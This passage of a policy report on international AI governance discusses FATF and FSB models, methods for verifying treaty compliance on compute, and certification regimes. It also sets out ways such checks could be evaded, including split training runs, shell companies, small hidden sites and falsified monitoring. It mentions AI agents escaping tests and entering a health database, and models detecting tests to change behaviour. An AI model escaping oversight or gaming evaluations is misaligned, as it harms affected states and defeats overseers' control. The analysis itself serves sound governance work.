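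The lower estimate seems more reliable because it draws on many more listed countries. Earlier research is also mixed. Kudrle (2009) found little effect on tax havens, while Collin and colleagues (2016) found that other countries sent 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments to a country after its listing. Grey-listing probably harms economies, but governments that expect to lose 7.6 per cent of GDP are likely overestimating the harm.

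None of this shows that money laundering has fallen. Lagarda and Verastegui say they did not measure it, and that some payments may have moved to informal channels or cryptocurrency, where they are harder to trace. They also cite research by Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that listing can trap developing countries in "superficial compliance" at real economic cost. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized well under 1 per cent of the criminal money passing through the financial system. FATF introduced effectiveness grades after that estimate, in 2013, partly to discourage countries from complying only on paper. Its current round of evaluations, the fifth, puts still more weight on results.

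### Who gets listed

None of the 22 jurisdictions on the grey list in June 2026 was a FATF member in its own right. Countries outside FATF have to follow standards they had little part in writing, and some of those listed, such as Haiti and South Sudan, have few officials to carry out an action plan. But FATF has also listed members, including South Africa and Turkey. Non-members take part through nine regional bodies, and FATF has begun inviting some of them to its meetings as guests.

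Politics also influences the lists. In 2021, India's foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, said that Pakistan was on the grey list because of India's efforts. FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the suspension was still in force three years later, according to *FATF Public Statements* (2026), a notice from Malta's financial intelligence unit (FIAU). But Russia is on neither list. Published criteria and grades limit how far governments can sway the results, but the final decision still requires consensus among FATF's members.

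The United States is the hardest test of FATF's ability to secure compliance without a treaty. FATF found in 2016 that American authorities often could not discover who really owned a company. Congress responded with the Corporate Transparency Act, which required tens of millions of companies to report their owners to FinCEN. FATF later raised the country's grade on this Recommendation to "largely compliant", partly because of that law, as JD Supra reported. But in August 2026, the Treasury permanently exempted domestic companies from the reporting requirement, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026).

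FATF published a new evaluation of the United States around 1 December 2026. According to Pycraft's *FATF US evaluation 2026* (2026), FATF rated the transparency of company ownership as low and placed the country in enhanced follow-up, which means more frequent reporting to FATF. FATF also criticised weak regulation of professionals outside the financial sector, according to PYMNTS's *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (2026).

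Unlike many intergovernmental bodies, FATF was willing to criticise its most powerful member in public. But enhanced follow-up is a milder measure than the grey list, and Money Laundering Bulletin's *The US might deserve poor marks in FATF's fifth MER* had already asked whether FATF would ever list the United States. A listing would require the United States to agree, or at least not to object. Even if FATF did list it, foreign banks could hardly stop dealing with the country that issues the dollar.

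### The Financial Stability Board and the techno-prudential idea

FATF grades individual countries, while the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 created after the financial crisis, looks for dangers to the financial system as a whole. The FSB's members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators. Its decisions do not bind them, but it still has considerable influence. Each year it names the banks whose failure could damage the world economy, currently about 30, and national regulators then make these banks hold more capital. The FSB also organises peer reviews of how members apply its standards.

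This kind of work is called macro-prudential. A supervisor looking at one bank might approve of its selling risky bonds in a crisis, but if a hundred banks sell at once, prices collapse and all of them suffer. The "techno-prudential" model that the UN AI Advisory Body suggested in 2023 would similarly bring together national AI frameworks. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist and member of the body, had proposed "technoprudentialism" that summer with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, including a Geotechnology Stability Board modelled on the FSB.

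The Advisory Body gave the idea only one paragraph, but the hypothetical agent that runs electricity networks shows how it might work. The regulator in country B can check whether its own network would survive a failure of the agent, but it may not know that forty other countries use the same agent, or that they all depend on one company's model. An AI stability board could map these shared dependencies and ask every regulator to test the same scenario, such as a faulty update that reaches all these networks overnight. It would need to know who uses which model, but not the model's weights or training methods.

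Bank supervisors have the legal power to demand such data and decades of experience deciding which figures matter. Few AI regulators have either. An AI board could start with critical industries, where electricity or aviation regulators can already ask companies what software they use.

### What AI regulators could borrow

Most AI reporting laws apply only after serious harm, but a rule that required companies to report suspicions would apply earlier. If someone asked three AI companies for different parts of a plan to make a pathogen, each company might see only an odd biology question. A national unit that received confidential reports from all three could put the parts together.

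AI companies would probably file too many reports if regulators punished them only for missing cases, so the duty should cover a few well-defined dangers. Privacy is a more serious objection. People tell chatbots things that no bank statement would reveal, and they would not know that a company had reported them. Reports about the behaviour of a company's own models, such as an agent escaping a test, avoid most of this problem and seem a better place to start.

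An American unit could have used an AI equivalent of the Egmont Group to warn Australia that an OpenAI agent had entered Australia's health database, if OpenAI had told the unit. Egmont's rule that recipients need consent to pass information on might also reassure governments that fear leaks. Cooperation between the United States and China would be harder. As of 2024, China's financial intelligence unit had not joined Egmont, to which Taiwan's unit belongs.

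Peer review could spread widely because it places few demands on companies. FATF's evaluators check whether the national regulator has the powers it needs and uses them, rather than searching a bank's accounts for launderers. A similar team could ask an AI regulator how many near misses it had heard of, how many it had investigated and whether any company had changed its practices as a result. The team would rarely need to see a trade secret. But few governments have enough experts on frontier AI to lend to such reviews. The reviews can also be slow. FATF's report on South Africa came out about two years after the evaluators' visit, and an AI regulator's performance could change completely in that time.

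Financial regulators have also long dealt with people who split their activity to stay below a threshold. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so criminals make several deposits of $9,000. Splitting deposits to avoid a report is therefore a crime, and banks add up the cash each customer brings in during a day.

Developers could evade rules based on training compute in the same way. Ansari notes that a customer turned away by one cloud provider could spread its work across several, or across several countries. If providers had to report any training run above 10^26 operations, a developer could perform 6 × 10^25 on one company's chips, then copy the half-trained model to another company and perform 6 × 10^25 more. The total would be 1.2 × 10^26, but neither provider would have to report it.

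Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for providers to count each customer's chip-hours and send a warning at set fractions of the threshold. If the warning came at half the threshold, both providers would send one, and a national unit could combine them if it knew that the two customers were the same. A developer could hide this by renting the chips through two shell companies, which is easier in a country that does not require companies to report their owners.

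### What could replace access to banks

Thousands of banks choose to avoid grey-listed countries because they fear fines and need access to dollars, so no government has to order them to. A poor evaluation of a country's AI rules would not automatically trigger a similar response.

Belfield would offer countries access to advanced chips in return for regulation, but this is a weak incentive for the United States or China. Insurers could refuse to cover AI systems from a badly regulated country, or the EU could keep those systems off its market. These measures would put pressure on developers, and through them on their governments. But a leading AI power could support its companies with government contracts and domestic sales, and foreign customers might be reluctant to give up the best models.

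FATF's methods might still be useful against AI havens. If the main AI powers agreed on strict rules, a developer could try to escape them by moving its training to a small country with cheap electricity and no regulator. That country would depend on imported chips, foreign investment and foreign customers, much as Monaco depends on foreign banks. The methods have worked best on places in that position, but using them for AI would require the United States and China to want the rules enforced.

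## How compliance with an AI agreement could be verified

Even if the United States and China wanted to enforce rules on AI, each would need evidence that the other was following them. The kind of evidence depends on the rule. If the rule bans training runs above a set size without notice, inspectors need to know how many advanced chips a country has and what those chips have been doing. If it bans deployment without tests, inspectors need to establish that somebody ran the tests properly and that the model on sale is the one that passed, and they can mostly ignore the number of chips.

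| Rule | What inspectors must establish | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above a set size without notice | How much computing each large cluster did, and that there are no hidden clusters | Chip registry, satellite images, inspections, workload records |
| No deployment without tests | That the developer tested the model it deployed | Test results, samples of the deployed model's output |
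| No further training of a model judged dangerous | That the developer has stopped | Workload records, power use, staff |
| No research on banned methods | What researchers are working on, perhaps with few chips | Whistleblowers, interviews, code reviews |

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into four claims for inspectors to check:

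1. The developer's account of how it used its chips is true.
2. What it did complies with the rules.
3. Its known data centres did nothing else.
4. There are no hidden data centres.

A government that wanted to cheat would lie about whatever inspectors were worst at checking. Thorough tests of every declared model would achieve little if the country had a secret data centre.

### What a large training run needs

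Suppose that a treaty requires notice of any training run above 10^26 operations, and assume that one chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The run then takes:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

A developer could finish it in 100 days with about 29,000 chips. In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, use about 10 megawatts (MW). If the developer's chips are similar, they would use about 29 MW, roughly as much as 24,000 American homes.

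The inspectors' job depends heavily on the choice of threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which would ban training above a fixed amount of compute. Those limits ranged from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. On the same assumptions, a 100-day run would need 290 chips to reach the lowest limit and 290,000 to reach the highest.

The table below lists the main methods. For hardware, the readiness ratings mostly follow Ansari.

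| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and location checks | Who owns the chips and roughly where they are | Near-term |
| Satellite images and power records | That a large data centre exists | Available now |
| On-site inspection | That the declared chips are present and working | Available now |
| Training records and replays | That a declared run happened as described | Needs research |
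| Meters in chips, network taps and outside sensors | How much the chips computed, and what kind of work it was | Needs research, with some laboratory results |
| Model testing | Some of what a model can do | In use; confidential testing is at the pilot stage |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any violation that staff know about | Available now |

### Counting chips and checking where they are

A registry would give each advanced chip an identity and record its owner and location from the factory onwards. This is feasible for new chips because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced ones, and only three companies make the memory they need. Existing chips are harder to find. According to figures from the research group Epoch AI, researchers could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten,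 who cite these figures, think investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That is enough for about 35 clusters of the size in the example.

A registry also goes out of date when owners resell or move chips. The United States already has this problem with its export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests that methods developed for export controls could later help monitor international agreements.

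One of these methods uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. If this takes 10 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip must be within 1,500 km of the server. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. But the method only works once a chip is installed and online, so it would miss chips that went missing on the way to the data centre. Someone who controlled a server or the network could also falsify the timings.

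*Tracking AI Chips*, a paper from CSET at Georgetown University, concluded that such checks would produce useful leads at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but that their serious shortcomings had received too little attention. It recommended sending inspectors to follow up the leads.

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require location checks for exported AI chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". However, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Congressman Bill Foster said representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him the company could meet them. Nvidia is also developing its own opt-in location checks, so the industry may object more to being forced to use the technology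 than to the technology itself.

Inspectors could instead pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby office. If a tenth of the 29,000 chips were missing, 22 requests would have a 90 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. Nuclear inspectors use the same logic. The disruption would be small, because a cluster of this size would already replace about 130 faulty chips a year at the rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite from an American supercomputing centre. Staff would still have to check that each chip was genuine.

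None of this shows what a chip is doing. A chip can be in its registered location and still be training a forbidden model.

### Looking for hidden data centres

Large data centres can be recognised from space mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery, which is unusual on such a small building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hotel's or a hospital's, and a site with 100 chips fits into a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which software searched satellite images for data centres. It found every one above 10 MW and missed every smaller one, though the test included only four smaller ones.

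Electricity records can help inspectors identify AI data centres because AI chips often run day and night, while most offices use less power after dark. But a steady load of 10 MW could also belong to a cryptocurrency mine, a paper mill or an aluminium smelter. Inspectors would also need the electricity company's cooperation, which a government could block.

The 29 MW site in the example is large enough for satellites to find if nobody is hiding it. But if a government wants to hide its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten do not think inspectors could rule out secret facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Intelligence agencies may be better at finding these than the published research suggests.

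### Inspecting a data centre

Once inside, inspectors can compare the serial numbers on a random sample of chips with the registry. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers allegedly stood in for servers that had already gone to China. One defendant also allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Inspectors should therefore check people's credentials and check that the machines work.

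Video inspections are cheaper than in-person ones, but AI can now generate convincing fake video in real time. An auditor can make such fakery harder by giving unpredictable instructions, such as asking staff to open a particular server rack or hold up a code.

Ansari rates physical inspection as ready for use, although it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. Inspectors walking through the example site could confirm that it had 29,000 working chips, but not whether the chips were being used to train a new model or answer customers' questions.

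### Checking what the chips did

Yonadav Shavit proposed an influential answer in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which takes its name from a language model. As Ansari describes the proposal and the earlier research behind it, the check would have four steps:

1. Software built into each chip regularly saves a snapshot of the model's weights and computes a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the snapshot changes.
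2. The chip stores the hash or sends it to a server that inspectors trust.
3. Inspectors collect the logs from a sample of chips.
4. The developer provides a record of the training run, and inspectors repeat parts of it to see whether they get the same results.

The hashes reveal almost nothing about the model, but they stop the developer from inventing a different history later. Repeating 1 per cent of the example run would take 29,000 chip-days, or 1,000 chips for about a month. Shavit suggested doing this on a neutral cluster that both sides trusted, but acknowledged that researchers had yet to develop a protocol that was both efficient and provably secure. In April 2026, Ansari still classed the method as needing research.

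Replaying a declared run cannot reveal an undeclared one. For that, inspectors have to account for the time of every chip:

unexplained chip-days = (chips × days) − declared work − idle time

Suppose a company has 50,000 chips for 100 days, or 5 million chip-days. It declares that it used 4 million to serve customers, and its chips were idle for another 900,000. The remaining 100,000 chip-days could have performed about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, far below the treaty's threshold of 10^26. But if the company had a million chips over the same period, a 3 per cent measurement error would come to 3 million chip-days, enough to exceed the threshold. A small percentage error can therefore hide a serious violation, as it can in a large plutonium plant.

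Better meters would reduce the error. The H100 already counts its operations, but its counters were designed to find faults, and Ansari thinks they offer little protection against an owner who wants to falsify the counts. Another design would put a separate processor in a sealed case with the AI chip to monitor everything going in and out. Ansari argues that the seal doesn't have to be unbreakable if breaking it leaves traces. Even a powerful state could hardly tamper with thousands of chips one at a time, though it might be able to plant a flaw at the factory.

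Inspectors could record the data that passes between chips to avoid relying on the chips themselves. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes recording the data that passes between a data centre's clusters and the outside world. This would probably need far fewer devices, but it would not capture the data that chips inside a cluster send one another. Inspectors would still have to match the recordings to the declared work.

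In the newest experiment, reported in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a sensor to measure the electric current supplied to a single chip and trained a detector on recordings of permitted work. The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained prohibited training, although it had been given no examples of such training. This only worked if the recordings of permitted work were complete and honestly made.

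Kimpson's test used a small model in a laboratory, and the method would be harder to use in a data centre. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, separate monitors on 29,000 chips would raise about 79,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors might solve this by responding only when thousands of monitors raised alarms at once, as should happen during a large training run.

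### Testing the model

Inspectors checking a rule on deployment need to link a test result to a particular model. When the model is tested, its developer could give them a hash of the weights. Later, inspectors could collect some of the deployed model's answers and compare them with the tested version's answers to the same questions. Small differences would not prove cheating, because the same model can give slightly different answers on different hardware.

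The developer may be reluctant to let anyone else run its model, and the inspectors may not want to reveal their questions in advance. Confidential computing can help with both problems. Each side encrypts its material so that only an agreed program on particular hardware can use it, and the hardware signs the result to show that it ran this program. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted the technique with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions, so the pilot is more useful as an example of how friendly parties can cooperate than as evidence that rivals could rely on the technique.

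### Asking the people involved

Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology and can reveal violations of any rule. They are especially useful for checking limits on research, which might leave little trace in a data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to do this, including whistleblowers, automated code reviews and sting operations.

Whistleblowing is more likely to expose a violation when more people know about it. Suppose 200 employees know about a secret training run, and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87 per cent. If only 20 people know, the chance falls to 18 per cent. In a country that imprisons whistleblowers, people's decisions would not be independent, and everyone might stay silent. As AI does more of the work of building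 new models, fewer people may need to know about a training run.

National intelligence agencies can look for violations in another country without its permission, but they may be unwilling to share their evidence. Without that evidence, other governments cannot check an accusation, which makes it a poor basis for a finding by an international body.

### Why a compute threshold weakens

If researchers discovered how to train an equally capable model with a third of the compute, the example run would take only 3.3 × 10^25 operations, and the developer would no longer have to give notice. The run would need only about 9,600 chips for 100 days, which would bring the site just under 10 MW, the level below which satellite detection becomes unreliable.

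Splitting a training run across several sites doesn't change the total compute used, but it reduces the amount at each site. A treaty would therefore have to count all the compute that goes into a model across all sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) across continents over ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether this method would work for the largest models.

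Training after the main run is harder to verify. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute. In the example, this would be fewer than 10^24 operations, which 290 chips could perform in 100 days. A developer can also use a large model to train a smaller one, or improve a model's answers by giving it more compute when people use it. One draft treaty would set a separate limit of 10^23 operations for later training. On the assumptions above, 29 chips could reach that limit in 100 days, so inspectors could enforce it only if they were already monitoring nearly every advanced chip.

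Governments could lower the main threshold as algorithms improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest tracking performance on a broad set of capability tests. When a new model matched an earlier one with less compute, experts would lower the threshold. This is better than leaving the threshold fixed, but each reduction would bring more companies under the treaty and require inspectors to find smaller sites.

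Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the search for hidden data centres would fail first as the threshold dropped. Tracking new chips and monitoring known ones should remain effective for longer, because inspectors can follow each chip. This is a good reason to set up a registry early. If governments registered nearly all chips while dangerous training still required tens of thousands of them, inspectors would have less need to search for small sites later.

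### Measuring capability

Inspectors could not determine what a model can do even from a perfect account of compute. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI with established arms control, where trained experts can check physical measurements against objective standards. Researchers are studying the internal workings of neural networks to understand them, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

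Inspectors who find 25 kg of uranium-235 know they have found a significant quantity, but they learn less from a test in which an AI model fails to design a pathogen. A more skilled user or better software tools might have helped the model succeed. As Rost noted, it might also have detected the test and changed its behaviour. If someone has copied the model, limits on the original developer no longer control its use.

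One option is to verify inputs such as chips and compute. Inspectors can count chips and estimate compute without determining what a model can do, and they can act before the model exists. This seems sound for the largest training runs, because few developers have the necessary chips and more compute has generally produced more capable models. It is much less convincing for fine-tuning and for small, efficient models.

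Inspectors can also check whether a developer followed procedures, such as running the agreed tests, having outsiders review the results and keeping the weights secure. These questions have fairly clear answers, and embedded evaluators already examine some of them. But a developer could follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model if the tests were bad. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that verification can show only whether a developer followed a technical rule, and that somebody else has to work out whether the rule makes people safer.

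They also argue for building partial confidence from six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, outside sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. If three independent methods each had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, together they would have an 87.5 per cent chance. In practice, the same government could threaten the staff, restrict the inspectors and interfere with the chips, so the chance of catching it would be lower. Still, a government might not risk a 100-day training run if others had a good chance of discovering it halfway through.

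To address the copying of models, Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of encrypting a model so that only monitored chips could run it. This might prevent a new model from being run on other chips if its weights had never leaked, but it would not restrict the use of weights that were already public.

Verification would probably give governments time to prepare for a capability rather than permanent control over it. Baker and colleagues accept that rules based on a fixed amount of compute will eventually fail as chips and algorithms improve. They think inspectors should focus on the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new dangers and prepare defences before many others have the same capabilities. This aim is more modest than the nuclear regime's, but it seems achievable for longer.

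### What inspectors would have to see

The strongest checks require the most sensitive information. Under Baker and colleagues' scheme, developers would declare their weights, training code, and training and usage data, the information a competitor or foreign spy would most want to steal. An agency that collected all of this in one place could become a top target for hackers.

The neutral cluster is meant to avoid this. A developer could put a lot of information into it, but only a short answer, such as "complied" or "did not comply", could come out. Like managed access at a chemical plant, this lets inspectors answer one question without learning everything else. But both sides would have to trust the cluster's hardware. If American companies designed its chips, China might suspect a backdoor, and the United States would have the same worry about Chinese chips.

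A yes-or-no answer also makes mistakes harder to correct. A developer told that it "did not comply" would want to know why, and other governments would want proof before they punished anyone. Revealing more detail would make the finding easier to defend but put the developer's secrets at greater risk. Ansari considers perfect privacy and perfect verification to be fundamentally in tension, which seems right, although better technology could ease the tradeoff.

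The location of data centres is less sensitive than what happens inside them. An enemy could use a list of sites to choose targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. Governments could therefore exchange lists of large data centres long before they were ready to let anyone examine a model.

Blunt rules are the easiest to verify without revealing secrets. If a treaty required a cluster to be switched off, inspectors could confirm this with cameras and a power meter, without learning anything about any model. A rule that let the cluster keep doing safe work would cost its owner far less, but inspectors would have to find out what the work was. Koopmanschap and Barten treat shutting down a site as the last resort when other checks leave too much doubt.

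## How states and companies could be held to account

The violator of an AI agreement will often be a company, but the obligations will belong to states. If OpenAI broke the rules, for example, an international body could find that the United States had failed in its obligations, but it could not fine the company.

Suppose an international body investigates the hypothetical power cut and finds that country A broke its treaty by letting a company sell its agent to country B untested. That finding could affect the company in three ways:

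- A could punish the company under its own law. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to make the banned activities crimes, and an AI treaty could do the same for selling an untested agent. Belfield suggested that governments could also stop developers that break the rules from accumulating advanced chips.
- B could demand that A, as a state, answer for the harm. A might then regulate the company more strictly or recover the cost from it.
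- B could ban the agent from its market.

The first option is the most direct, but it relies on the government that failed to enforce the test in the first place.

### When a state answers for a company

The UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, set out the general rules on state responsibility in 2001. A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. A private company's conduct is usually not attributable to the state, but it can be if, for example, the government instructed or controlled it. A developer that carried out cyberattacks on a government's orders would probably meet this test, but one whose AI agents escaped during its own research would not.

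But a state can also be responsible for its own failure to prevent harm. Its duty of due diligence requires reasonable efforts to stop activities on its territory from seriously harming other states. The classic case concerned a privately owned smelter at Trail in Canada, whose fumes damaged crops and forests in the United States. In 1941, arbitrators held Canada responsible and set limits on the smelter's emissions. They could rule only because both governments had agreed to arbitration. In a 2010 case about a pulp mill, the International Court of Justice explained that due diligence is a duty of conduct, which means a state that took proper precautions has not broken it just because harm occurred.

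Australia would find it hard to use this rule over the OpenAI agent that entered its health database. Germany and Japan say due diligence is binding in cyberspace, but Britain and Israel have said that states' practice has not yet established such a rule. Australia would also have to show that the United States knew or should have known of the danger and failed to take reasonable steps. There is no public evidence that American officials knew about the agents at the time, and governments have not agreed on what would count as reasonable steps.

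Both problems should shrink. After the Hugging Face breach, no government can easily claim it could not have foreseen an AI agent escaping from a test. A treaty that required particular tests and reports would also make it much easier to prove that a state had done too little.

A treaty could make states liable without proof of fault, as space law does. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, states are responsible for what their private companies do in space, and a 1972 convention makes the launching state pay for any damage on the ground. After a Soviet nuclear-powered satellite scattered debris over Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million. The United States and China accepted both space treaties, but they would probably resist the same rule for AI. Governments ran almost all launches when they negotiated the space treaties, whereas an AI rule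 would make them pay for the mistakes of private developers with customers worldwide.

### Who can block each consequence

| Consequence | Who decides | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | The international body's staff or experts | Member states, if they must approve publication |
| Peer pressure | Other member governments | Often any member, if decisions need consensus, as FATF listings do |
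| Loss of votes or benefits | Members, as when the OPCW suspended Syria's voting rights | A large enough minority |
| Trade measures | Each importing country | Nobody in advance, though a trade tribunal may later rule against them |
| Dispute settlement | Judges or arbitrators | The accused state, by refusing consent |
| Sanctions or force | The UN Security Council | Any of its five permanent members |

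The Security Council has the strongest powers, and the IAEA can already refer nuclear violations to it. A decision needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes recommending a peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions or force, so the United States and China could each veto sanctions against themselves.

The veto can also block enforcement of a court's ruling. In 1986, the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by arming rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. Nicaragua asked the Security Council to call on the United States to comply, and the United States vetoed the resolution. Since 2022, the General Assembly has met to debate each new veto. These debates may embarrass the country that cast the veto, but they do not overturn it.

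The Council might still be useful against smaller countries. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) point out in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that all five permanent members want to prevent global catastrophes and to stop smaller actors from using AI to threaten them. But they describe referrals to the Council as highly politicised and argue that AI needs faster responses.

Courts are easier to avoid than the Council. Neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so another country could usually sue them there only under a treaty that provided for it. The World Trade Organization used to have a stronger system, in which a losing government could not veto a ruling. Its appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. A government that loses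 can now leave the case unresolved by appealing.

Trade measures are the only strong consequence in the table that a country can impose without other countries' permission. They can also hurt a company directly by taking away its customers.

### The aviation model

Civil aviation combines international audits with national trade measures. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, audits governments rather than airlines. It checks whether each state has adequate aviation laws, licenses pilots and airlines properly, and fixes safety problems. It publishes how well each state complies. If it finds a serious failure of oversight, it can issue a "significant safety concern". Other governments then decide for themselves whether to restrict that country's airlines.

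Thailand shows how much those decisions can vary. ICAO audited Thailand's aviation authority in early 2015, found that it had not checked airlines properly before licensing them, and published a significant safety concern in June. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines. In December, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) downgraded Thailand after its own assessment, which stopped Thai airlines from opening new routes to the United States. The EU did not ban any Thai airlines. ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017, after Thailand had checked its airlines again, but the FAA did not restore the country's rating until 2025.

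ICAO also helps countries improve. According to Trager and colleagues, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went to Kyrgyzstan to train officials after ICAO audited the country in 2016. Such help gives a poor country a realistic way to comply, which a ban alone would not.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues would apply this model to civilian AI through a new International AI Organization (IAIO). It would work in four steps:

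1. The IAIO and national regulators agree on minimum standards.
2. Each state writes the standards into its law and supervises its own companies.
3. The IAIO checks whether the state has adequate laws and can enforce them, and certifies the state if it does.
4. Certified states ban imports of products that contain AI from uncertified states. They can also refuse to sell those states advanced chips.

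The proposal gives an example of what the standards might require. States would license any model trained with more than 10^24 operations, any company training models above a set amount of compute, and any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. Regulators would adjust the limits as algorithms improved. Small countries could ask the IAIO to monitor companies for them, but would still impose any penalties themselves.

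The proposal's most original idea is that the IAIO could make enforcing the trade bans a condition of certification. Governments are often reluctant to punish a violator, because each bears a cost and would prefer others to act. Under this rule, a state that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate. States would then enforce the bans by default, and would have to cooperate to avoid doing so.

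Whether an import ban persuaded other countries to join would depend on how much the first members bought from them. Suppose a developer in an uncertified country would have to spend $1 billion a year to meet the standards, and makes a 30 per cent profit on foreign sales. If certified countries buy $6 billion of its products a year, a ban would cost it $1.8 billion in annual profit, so it would want its government to join. If they buy only $2 billion, the ban would cost it $600 million, and staying out would be cheaper.

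*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major players could start the organisation and use their trade policies to attract others. The EU could probably make joining worthwhile for many foreign developers, but a group of small countries could not.

### Objections to certification

The United States and China may not want the same rules. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the permanent members of the Security Council have more divergent interests over AI than over nuclear power or aviation. They propose reserving seats on the IAIO's board for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. That might make joining more attractive, but it would not stop a powerful member from leaving. They also accept that the mandatory trade bans could collapse if a few key markets left.

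Governments would also worry about spying. Certification would partly solve this, because American regulators would inspect American companies and Chinese regulators would inspect Chinese ones. The IAIO would still need technical knowledge to write good standards. If a company found a way to train models with a tenth of the compute, its government might want a lower licensing threshold, but explaining why could reveal the discovery. Trager and colleagues suggest the government could recommend the new threshold without giving its reasons. They admit this would be less persuasive, and a rival would probably suspect a trick.

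AI would be harder to stop at a border than an aircraft. Customers can use a foreign model over the internet, and a car designed with an uncertified model looks like any other car. Trager and colleagues say that export controls would have to change to handle software, and point to forestry, where certifiers trace wood through the whole supply chain. Tracing might work for large companies that buy AI under contract, but it seems much less likely to work for models that anyone can download.

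Better tracing would not fix another weakness in the aviation comparison. Banning an airline from a country prevents its planes from crashing there, but an AI agent can break into a country's computers even if nobody there has bought it. OpenAI's agents did not need permission to operate in Australia. A trade ban would therefore protect people mainly by pushing the developer's government to regulate, and the danger would remain if that government still did not act.

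Certifying whole countries can also be unfair to individual companies. A careful developer would lose its customers if its government was lax, and a careless one in a certified country could keep trading until its regulator caught it. This unfairness may be worth accepting, because inspecting every company would require far more staff and access to far more secrets. The larger gap is that the proposal excludes military AI.

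There is a precedent for defending such bans under trade law. In the 1990s, the United States banned shrimp imports from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. WTO judges ruled in 1998 that the United States had applied the ban unfairly. In 2001, they accepted a revised version that let countries use different but comparably effective methods. AI bans based on published standards and fair audits would be easier to defend than bans aimed at a rival.

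Trager and colleagues also cite research finding that treaties linked to trade or finance are much more likely to have their intended effects. This supports the general approach, although governments may include trade penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation with 46 member states, drafted what it calls the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Its Framework Convention requires governments to ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Enforcing it is largely up to each government:

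- Each party must report on how it applies the Convention within two years of joining, and periodically after that.
- Each party must set up an independent national body to oversee compliance.
- A Conference of the Parties can discuss problems and make recommendations, but cannot impose penalties.
- Parties must settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means that they choose themselves.

The Conference can restrict the participation of a state that the Council of Europe has expelled for serious human rights violations, but not of a state that has only broken the AI treaty. Governments must consider whether to ban uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights, but according to the Convention's explanatory report, each government decides for itself which uses are incompatible.

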